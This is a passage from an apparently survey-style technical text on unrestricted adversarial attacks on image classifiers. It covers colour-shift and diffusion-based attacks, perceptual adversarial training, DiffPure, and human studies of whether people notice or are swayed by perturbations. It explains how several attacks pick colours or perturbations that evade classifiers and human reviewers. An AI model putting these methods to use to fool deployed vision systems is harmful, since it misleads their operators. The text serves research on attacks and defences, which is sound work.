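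DeepFool's low score on ImageNet is also suspicious, because its perturbations are usually invisible. Image size may explain the score, since ColorFool keeps a photograph at its original resolution, while DeepFool and the other restricted attacks work at the network's smaller input size. On CIFAR-10, whose images are all 32 by 32 pixels, DeepFool scores only 0.03 below the original images. A better test is to show recoloured pictures to people, as *SCOOTER* (2025) later did for several colour attacks, including the hue shift.

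## ReColorAdv and cAdv: recolouring guided by gradients

ColorFool draws its colours at random and keeps the first set that fools the network. Two attacks from 2019, ReColorAdv and cAdv, use the network's gradients to choose the colours instead. ReColorAdv shifts all the colours in a picture slightly according to a single rule, while cAdv repaints the picture with the help of a second neural network.

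### One rule for every pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, started from the observation that people notice a uniform change less than separate changes to each pixel. Slightly darkening a whole photograph may go unnoticed, while noise of the same strength is easy to see. ReColorAdv therefore looks for one function f that turns each colour into a new colour, and applies it to every pixel:

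(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ))

Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional attack. Pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour, whereas an additive attack such as DeepFool can change each pixel separately.

Suppose that, in a greyscale picture, f leaves black (0) unchanged, darkens mid-grey (0.5) by 0.1 and darkens white (1) by 0.06. The attack interpolates for any brightness in between, so a brightness of 0.75, which is halfway between mid-grey and white, falls by 0.08.

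| Pixel | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.03, excludes this picture because every pixel changes by more than that. A budget of 0.1 would allow it, but would also allow independent changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, which look like heavy noise. The functional attack, by contrast, cannot turn pixel 1 into 0.53 and pixel 2 into 0.47, although the small ℓ∞ budget allows both changes.

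An attacker can also apply the function first and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Pixels 1 and 2 could then end at 0.43 and 0.37, which neither attack can achieve alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove a general version of this result for functions that multiply every brightness by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, combined with a smaller ℓ∞ budget ε₁. It holds for any picture with at least one pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂. The attacker multiplies the whole picture by 1 − ε₂ and then brightens some other pixel by ε₁. The ℓ∞ attack alone could not have made the resulting picture, because the bright pixel has changed by more than ε₁, and the function alone could not have made it, because no single factor accounts for both pixels.

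A functional attack generally needs larger changes than an additive one because it must change all pixels of the same colour in the same way. The gradient for a colour is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels that have it. If two pixels share a colour, and brightening one helps the attack as much as brightening the other hurts it, their gradients cancel. An additive attack would brighten the first and darken the second.

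### Colour grid and smoothness penalty

For colour pictures, ReColorAdv works best in CIELUV, a colour space similar to Lab. The attack stores a shift for each point on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours. A pixel's shift is a weighted average of the shifts at the eight surrounding grid points. No shift may exceed 0.06 when each coordinate is scaled from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Feizi also tested the attack on ordinary red, green and blue values with shifts of up to 0.1, about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit.

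These limits still allow similar colours to move in opposite directions. With a finer grid for lightness, for instance, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. ReColorAdv therefore penalises differences between the shifts sⱼ and sₖ at neighbouring grid points:

minimise max(g(x′), 0) + 0.05 · (sum over neighbours of ‖sⱼ − sₖ‖₂)

As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, g is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack takes 300 gradient steps and keeps the best result. The penalty matters especially for CIFAR-10, because the grid has 16,384 points and a picture has only 1,024 pixels. Without the penalty, pixels with slightly different colours could often change colour almost independently.

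ACE, a related attack, replaces the grid with a curve made of straight segments for each colour channel, as Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) explain in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*.

### ReColorAdv against robust networks

Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10, alone and combined with an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 and StAdv, which moves parts of the picture by tiny distances. The table gives the accuracy of several networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

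| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv and ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| On ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| On all three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES, on ℓ∞ | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations protected a network against ReColorAdv slightly better than training on ReColorAdv itself. ColorFool and the hue shift, by contrast, fooled adversarially trained networks almost every time. ReColorAdv was probably easier to defend against because its bound keeps its colour changes to only a few times the size of those in ℓ∞ training.

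The combined attacks are much stronger than either alone. The ℓ∞-trained network classified 50.6% of images correctly under ReColorAdv and 30.6% under the ℓ∞ attack, but only 8.9% under both together. Some of this drop is expected because the combined attack can change each pixel more. Laidlaw and Feizi also measured the visible change with a learned measure of similarity and found that adding the second attack increased this change only slightly and sometimes reduced it.

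The choice of colour space made a large difference. The ℓ∞-trained network kept an accuracy of 74.9% against the RGB version of the attack, compared with 50.6% against the CIELUV version. The RGB version also produced conspicuous bright green patches in one example.

Converting pictures to greyscale did not help against ReColorAdv, because the attack can change lightness as well as colour. An ordinary network that received only greyscale pictures had an accuracy of 4.1% under the attack, compared with 3.0% for the colour version.

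### cAdv: repainting a greyscale picture

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) dropped the limit on the size of the colour change. Their attack, cAdv, uses a colourisation network trained on real photographs to colour black-and-white ones. The network takes the picture's lightness, a set of colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply, and predicts a colour for every pixel.

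The attack passes the recoloured image to the classifier and traces the gradient back through the colourisation network to the hints and the mask. It adjusts both until the classifier's label changes. A second version adjusts the colourisation network's weights.

To keep the picture plausible, cAdv groups the pixels into clusters of similar colour and preserves the low-entropy clusters, whose colours the colourisation network predicts with the most confidence. ColorFool instead uses a hand-written list of sensitive regions to decide which colours to protect. Yuan and colleagues object that fixing the colours of cAdv's low-entropy clusters leaves the attack fewer options.

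### Natural Color Fool: borrowing colours from photographs

Yuan and colleagues' own attack, Natural Color Fool, takes its colours from a library with 20 colour distributions for each of 150 types of thing, such as cars or mountains. A segmentation network identifies what is in the picture. The attack draws a distribution for each type of thing present and mixes them in proportion to their areas. It then gives the whole picture the average colour and spread of this mixture:

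x′ = T(x − average colour of the picture) + average colour of the mixture

T is a 3 × 3 matrix that stretches and rotates the colours. If each pixel had only a brightness value, T would be a single number. For example, if the picture has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1, and the mixture has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2, then T is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.8.

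Natural Color Fool applies the same formula to every pixel, so it is also a functional attack, but its function is much simpler than ReColorAdv's and its changes are far larger. It tries 50 mixtures on a substitute network and picks the one that comes closest to fooling that network, or fools it most clearly. It then uses 15 gradient steps to adjust each entry of T by up to 0.2. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

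The library contributes more to transfer than the gradient steps and repetitions do. ResNet-50 misclassified 47.7% of the images made against Inception-v3. This rate fell to 33.0% without the gradient steps and repetitions, and to about 14% without the library. For the original photographs, it was 7.5%.

### Transfer and defences

Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each column heading below gives the network the attacker used, followed by the network tested. The figures are error rates.

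| Images | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, DeiT-S | Inception-v3, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.1% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 22.9% | 9.2% | 25.3% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 38.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| cAdv | 100% | 41.2% | 30.4% | 20.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 47.7% |

Gradients made ReColorAdv and cAdv more successful than ColorFool, which uses random colours, on the network under attack, but their images did not always transfer better to other networks. They transferred better than ColorFool's when made against ResNet-18 but worse when made against Inception-v3, perhaps because the gradient attacks exploited peculiarities of that network. Natural Color Fool had the lowest success rate on ResNet-18 itself, but its images transferred best throughout.

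The next table shows how well several defences resisted images made against Inception-v3. It gives the errors each attack added, in percentage points.

| Tested network | ReColorAdv | cAdv | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, undefended | 8.5 | 12.0 | 46.3 |
| VGG-19 with JPEG compression | 9.5 | 13.2 | 45.2 |
| VGG-19 with greyscale conversion | 7.7 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 3.7 | 13.6 | 32.0 |
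| ResNeXt, adversarially trained | 4.5 | 13.3 | 40.3 |

JPEG compression made almost no difference to any of the three attacks. Greyscale conversion removed nearly all of cAdv's effect, as it had with ColorFool, but did little against ReColorAdv, in line with the CIFAR-10 results. The adversarially trained networks were more robust to ReColorAdv's small shifts than to the larger changes of the other two attacks.

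### Diffusion models

Newer semantic attacks are not limited to colour. They use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Most of these attacks rework an existing photograph:

1. Compress the photograph into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and add some noise.
2. Add a perturbation to the noisy latent.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, and decode the result into a picture.
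4. Show the picture to a substitute network, trace the gradient back through all these steps and improve the perturbation.

Because the diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, it tends to turn the perturbation into plausible changes of texture, colour and detail. Two such methods are DiffAttack, which keeps the result close to the original, and ACA, which can also change what the picture contains.

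*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates pictures from scratch. It focuses on natural mistakes, which often come from misleading context. For example, a network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. To add such context, NatADiff steers a diffusion model partly towards the true class and partly towards a prompt that names two classes, such as "banana and burger". It also follows the gradient of a substitute network, averaged over transformed copies of the picture so that faint perturbations tend to cancel out.

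The table gives error rates for images made to fool ResNet-50. For NatADiff, the second class was the one most similar in meaning to the true class.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H, a large vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 13.3% | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 33.4% | 28.2% | 17.2% |
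| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 53.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% |

AutoAttack's images barely transferred, while NatADiff's fooled the adversarially trained network almost as often as the ordinary Inception-v3. But NatADiff's figures are not directly comparable with those of attacks that alter photographs, because a picture that blends a burger with a banana may not have one correct label. When the two blended classes are similar, a wrong label may also be only slightly wrong.

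Networks may also misclassify many generated pictures without any attack. In the same comparison, a simpler diffusion attack used only the substitute network's gradient and aimed at random classes. It produced error rates of 26% to 40% on every other network, and these rates hardly depended on which substitute the attacker had used, so much of this error probably comes from the generated pictures themselves. Similarly, Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success rate of their random-target attacks on ViT-H.

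Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, returned to altering photographs. For each one, they fine-tuned the diffusion model until it produced a close copy that fooled the substitute network. They compared their attack with earlier ones on seven other ImageNet classifiers and on two models that connect pictures with language. They used CLIP to pick the best of 1,000 labels for each picture, and asked LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, whether the picture belonged to its correct class. ResNet-50 was the substitute network for all the images in this table.

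| Images | Seven other classifiers, average error | CLIP error | LLaVA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| ColorFool | 24.0% | 33.9% | 6.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 28.1% | 34.6% | 7.3% |
| cAdv | 33.4% | 39.6% | 8.6% |
| Natural Color Fool | 48.9% | 38.1% | 7.6% |
| ACA | 63.3% | 56.3% | 22.0% |
| DiffAttack | 67.3% | 55.9% | 15.6% |
| TRAIL | 75.1% | 70.4% | 25.1% |

Recolouring had almost no effect on LLaVA, and even TRAIL fooled it on only a quarter of the pictures. But the test was easier for LLaVA than for the other networks, because it only had to confirm or reject one class.

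DiffAttack transferred better than ACA here but worse in Collins and colleagues' comparison, so the ranking depends on the test. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) attributes DiffAttack's weaker transfer to its emphasis on keeping changes invisible.

Diffusion attacks also need a lot of memory, because computing the gradient normally requires storing the result of every denoising step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, made the steps exactly reversible, so the intermediate results can be reconstructed when needed instead of stored. They also confine the perturbation to broad, low-frequency patterns in the latent, which transfer better than fine ones, and report higher success rates than earlier diffusion attacks. Such methods still depend on a substitute network, whose boundaries may differ from the target's. *Discovering Natural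 Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) argues that attacks that query the target directly are more effective for this reason.

### A learned measure of visual similarity

Training a network against one kind of change leaves it open to others. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) therefore replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look.

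To calculate it, a program runs both pictures through an image classifier and records the activity in its layers. At each position in a layer, the activity is a list of numbers, one per channel. The program scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

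Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the two pictures differ only at one position, where the activity is (3, 4) for the first and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling each to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 makes the layer's contribution 0.14. If the second picture's activity were (6, 8), double the first's, the contribution would be zero, because scaling keeps only the proportions between channels.

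With AlexNet as the classifier, average LPIPS distances correlated closely (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed the changes made by different attacks.

LPIPS values are also similar for different attacks that are about equally visible, whereas the attacks' pixel norms vary widely. A moderate LPIPS budget can cover all these attacks, but an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget large enough to cover them would make training impractical.

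### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training keeps Mądry and colleagues' two nested problems and changes only the limit on the attack:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of J(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner attack increases the loss, with a penalty for any distance beyond ε. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the distance with either a separate AlexNet or the network being trained. They tested the trained networks on attacks not used to train either version. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks listed before it, and the last column gives the accuracy under the strongest attack limited by LPIPS.

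| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| On ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On the worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
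| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Both perceptually trained networks were more robust to ReColorAdv than the network trained on it. They also did at least as well against all four attacks combined as the network trained on those attacks, and took about a quarter as long to train. The AlexNet version gave the best combined protection, but its accuracy on clean images was 23 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

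On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training was less effective against recolouring. The accuracies below also cover a fifth attack, which perturbs the data that JPEG files store.

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| On ℓ2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| On ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
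| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Here, training on ReColorAdv gave much better protection against that attack but none against all five attacks combined. Perceptual training achieved more than twice the combined accuracy of the next best method.

The strongest LPIPS attack still fooled every network on most images, so perceptual training does not secure a network even when changes are limited by LPIPS, the measure used in training. It is also not meant to cover large recolourings such as ColorFool's, because Laidlaw and colleagues train only against changes that people would not notice.

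### Removing the perturbation with a diffusion model

A newer defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an input image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Xue and colleagues tested it on images made against MobileNet-v2, a small classifier. The error rate after purification was 58.9% for ReColorAdv, 65.0% for cAdv, 66.8% for ColorFool and 77.4% for TRAIL.

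These rates are much higher than those for JPEG compression in the same test, which were 17.3%, 11.1%, 19.6% and 56.8%. Purification may itself damage the photographs, since even the simple hue and saturation shift led to errors on 55.3% of them. Without the error rate for purified but otherwise unaltered photographs, we cannot tell how many of the errors the attacks caused.

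## Whether people notice the changes

Recolouring and diffusion attacks have no limit on pixel changes, so an attacker could in principle replace a dog with a cat and count that as a success. Such attacks expose a network's failure only if people still see the original object in the result. There are three separate questions: whether a person notices that the picture was altered, whether it looks natural on its own, and whether the person would still give it the original label. Four invented cases show how the answers can differ.

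| Altered picture | Alteration noticed? | Natural on its own? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a very faint pattern added | no | yes | yes |
| Red car repainted blue | only beside the original | yes | yes |
| Horse on a lawn repainted purple | yes | no | yes |
| Handwritten 1 with a stroke added, so it reads as 7 | only beside the original | yes | no |

The last picture is not an adversarial example, because a network that labels it 7 is right.

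Researchers can test whether people notice a change or whether they find the result natural. *StyleFool* (2022), which attacks video classifiers, tested both with separate groups of 80 people. One group rated single clips from "very unnatural" to "very natural", and the other saw each altered clip beside its original and had to pick out the original. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people only whether single pictures looked "natural and realistic". Pictures with pixel changes of up to 16/255 were judged natural and realistic 77.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for camouflaged objects with no pixel limit. Every picture in that test was altered, so these rates can't be compared with a rate for ordinary photographs.

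### SCOOTER's definition

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues combine the questions about labels and noticing in one definition. It starts from a photograph x with exactly one correct label, which the network gets right. An attack without a pixel-norm limit turns x into x′. If R is the rating a person gives for how real a picture looks, x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example when it meets three conditions:

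1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The network gives x′ a different label.
3. |average R(x′) − average R(x)| ≤ Δ

The third condition compares x′ with the collection the original came from. Many ImageNet pictures are blurred or badly lit, so an altered ImageNet picture can be too and still meet the condition. The definition excludes pictures generated from scratch, such as NatADiff's, because they have no original.

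The experiments tested the second and third conditions but not the first, because participants never said what a picture showed. This matters most for the diffusion attack ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so the original label may no longer fit some of them.

### How the study worked

The researchers selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show one ImageNet object and no obvious editing. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified all of these photographs correctly. For each attack, a new group of people recruited online went through three stages:

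1. **Colour vision.** Participants looked for digits hidden in five patterns of coloured dots. One wrong answer disqualified them.
2. **Comprehension.** They saw six pairs of pictures and had to identify the edited one in at least five.
3. **Rating.** They rated 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were originals, 50 came from the attack and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were heavily corrupted pictures, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. The researchers discarded anyone who failed two.

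These checks removed many people. In the first experiment, 17 of 128 recruits failed the colour test, although all had said they were not colour-blind. Another 16 failed the comprehension check, and five failed the attention checks. After other dropouts, 74 remained. Carelessness probably explains some of the colour-test failures, since many participants never chose the option for "no digit".

Each participant saw a random selection of pictures, so most altered ones appeared without their originals. But participants knew to look for changes, since the study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and there was a leaderboard for correct answers. The instructions also told them to count social-media filters, greyscale and unusual colours as modifications, so a picture can be marked as modified even if it looks like an ordinary edited photograph.

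### The tolerance of 0.2

To choose Δ, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated how each group rated the originals. In the experiment on the hue and saturation shift, the average was 0.92, but groups ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. Ratings of unaltered photographs can therefore differ from the average by almost 0.2 depending on who does the rating. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.2 to allow for this variation, without measuring the point at which people start to notice a change.

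An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because it may miss a difference for lack of data. *SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap in how real they look is larger than 0.2 until the data rule this out. If the measured gap is 0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15, the attack passes. If the interval is instead −0.06 to 0.26, an ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the attack would fail the equivalence test because the true gap could still exceed 0.2.

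### Every attack failed

The main study had 346 participants and covered three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. The last row of the table shows a later experiment with 50 more people. "Success" is the share of the 2,966 photographs on which the attack fooled the network, and the gap is the average rating of the originals minus that of the altered pictures.

| Attack | Participants | Success | Altered | Originals | Gap |
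|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

AdvPP is a diffusion attack designed to preserve the picture's meaning. GA-DMI-FSA makes its pictures against a group of other networks and searches for the smallest change to each picture that is enough to fool a network.

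None of the attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't prove that people see a difference, but the gaps were at least five times the tolerance of 0.2. The p-value for a gap below 0.2 was 1.000 for each of the six main attacks and 0.9998 for GA-DMI-FSA, so a test in the opposite direction would have confirmed a gap above 0.2 for every attack. The pooled gap across the six main experiments was 2.14 points, about 1.7 standard deviations of the individual ratings.

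The attacks changed the images in different ways. Natural Color Fool often gave the whole picture a strong tint, cAdv added patches of colour, and the hue shift tended towards grey. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds.

The study did not test ColorFool, so its results do not extend to that attack. ColorFool's colour rules differ from those of the attacks in the table, so people might notice its changes more or less often.

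Ratings also depend on what else participants see. The originals scored lower alongside pictures from AdvPP, ACA and GA-DMI-FSA, probably because subtler changes made people suspicious of every picture. Participants also spent more than eight seconds per picture on AdvPP and ACA, compared with about six for the other main attacks. The gap between the ratings of original and altered pictures is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the altered pictures alone. For example, altered pictures from the hue shift scored higher than those from ACA, but ACA had the smaller gap.

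Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. Their figures instead suggest a trade-off, though seven attacks are too few to be sure. The attacks that fooled the network more often were generally easier to spot, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

The test also pools all the pictures from an attack, so its verdict describes their average, although the definition applies to a single picture. Some of the pictures may have passed as real, and an attacker who needs only one convincing picture can make many and keep the best.

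### A different verdict on cAdv

cAdv did much better in an earlier test by its designers, reported in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Online workers saw an altered picture and an original for three seconds and chose which was realistic. They chose cAdv's picture 42.7% to 47.6% of the time, depending on the version; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, even 47.6% is probably a real departure from chance, but a small one.

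The question the workers were asked explains part of the disagreement. If a blue car and a red car both look plausible, a worker has to guess which is realistic, even if the difference between them is obvious. The workers also had little time and no instructions about typical edits, and the pictures they saw only had to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. To fool a robust network, cAdv probably has to use stronger colours.

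Fazlija and colleagues tested whether the visibility of the changes depends on the network attacked. They counted how many of four other networks each altered picture fooled, and this count had almost no relation to the human ratings (rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08). They infer that the visibility is not specific to the network they attacked. But all these pictures were made to fool the robust network, so the test cannot show how visible the same attacks would be against an ordinary one.

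### Programs as judges

Testing one attack on people costs about £215. For a cheaper first screen, Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, rate every image on the same scale, for at most about $4.90 per attack. The last column gives the share of images GPT-4o placed on the correct side of zero.

| Pictures | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
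| Originals | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o reliably detected four of the six attacks, so it can save researchers the cost of a human study when an attack is obvious. It cannot replace human studies entirely, because it judged most of AdvPP's pictures to be real. Comparing average ratings works better than judging pictures one by one. GPT-4o rated AdvPP's pictures 1.31 points below the originals on average, compared with 1.11 points for people. Newer models may do better.

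Standard image-quality measures did worse. The Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of pictures, ranked Natural Color Fool closest to the originals and AdvPP farthest, the reverse of the human result. Collection size may explain part of this, since the distance tends to be larger for small collections and AdvPP supplied only about 240 pictures, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

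Measures that compare each altered picture with its original did not reliably match human ratings either. The best of the 15 tested, a neural network called TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for the hue shift, but less than 0.3 for every other attack and slightly below zero for cAdv. The 15 also included LPIPS, the distance used in perceptual adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS, but they made an easier comparison, between averages for whole attacks, and showed participants both versions of each picture.

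### Spotting small perturbations

The pixel limit in restricted attacks is supposed to make the changes invisible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested this with 330 people, using 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds. Participants first saw examples of a strong and a faint perturbation, then judged whether each of 50 pictures had been perturbed. The pictures were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four perturbed under different ℓ∞ limits.

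| ℓ∞ limit | How often people detected the perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | almost never |
| 2/255 | seldom |
| 4/255 | more than half the time |
| 8/255 | more than 80% of the time |

People who are looking for a perturbation of 4/255, the usual limit in ImageNet tests, can often find it. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, but the survey did not include images as small as CIFAR-10's. The survey also made detection easier than usual by letting participants compare several versions of the same photograph.

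Other studies found lower rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people trying to identify altered pictures of faces did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 27.4% of altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, even though they knew some pictures were altered.

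How noticeable a perturbation is evidently depends on its pattern as well as its size. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Since all 40 pictures were altered and everyone had to pick half, these figures can be used to rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

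Laidlaw and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another method. They showed people two pictures for one second each, separated by a short blank screen, and asked whether the pictures were the same. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. LPIPS predicted their answers better than the ℓ2 length of the perturbation did, even when LPIPS used an untrained network. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, accordingly does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible, even at 8/255.

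### When nobody is looking

If a program processes pictures without human review, it makes no difference whether a person would notice the attack. Occasional checks catch few altered pictures. If staff look at one picture in a hundred and spot 80% of the altered ones they see, 99.2% of all altered pictures still get through.

Automatic processing can be a bigger obstacle to an attack than human notice. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) treat escaping human notice, escaping automatic detection and surviving compression as separate properties. One attack, SimBA-DCT, did well in their survey of 127 people. But only 1.3% of its pictures kept nearly all their effect after JPEG compression, and a detector caught about 47% of its pictures with no false alarms.

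When people see a picture without the original, how natural it looks matters more than how much it was changed. They can't tell, for example, that a blue car used to be red. The picture doesn't always need to look natural, though. Someone who recolours a holiday photograph to hide its location from a classifier may not mind if friends can tell that it has been edited. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) similarly argues that requiring changes to be imperceptible is not enough to describe real threats.

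Whether people notice the changes matters most when a person supervises the network. Redgrave and Czajka consider the smallest perturbations the most dangerous in such systems, because the operator can't see what caused the mistake. If the noise were visible, the operator could work out why the network failed.

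## Whether small perturbations sway human observers

People may be influenced by a perturbation whether or not they notice it, and the studies of noticing did not test for this influence. Other experiments asked people to name or compare objects in pictures that an attack had pushed towards a wrong class. The perturbations swayed people in the direction the attacker intended, but only slightly.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

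Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool a viewer the attacker cannot inspect. They also gave the networks a first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture more the farther it is from the centre of the gaze. They based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque vision and the position of the screen. This kept the attack from depending on details that a viewer's eye would lose.

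The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They perturbed each picture towards the other class in its pair, with an ℓ∞ size of 32/255. This is eight times the usual limit in ImageNet tests. People could see the perturbation, but with enough time they would generally still give the picture its original label.

The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashing random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to name its class. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so even a weak effect of the perturbation can show up in their error rate. The short exposure also leaves little time for feedback between the brain's visual areas, a kind of processing that the attacked networks lack.

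A perturbation could cause errors simply by making the picture harder to see, so the experiment had two controls:

- **Flipped perturbations.** The researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. It kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the labels of two networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images.
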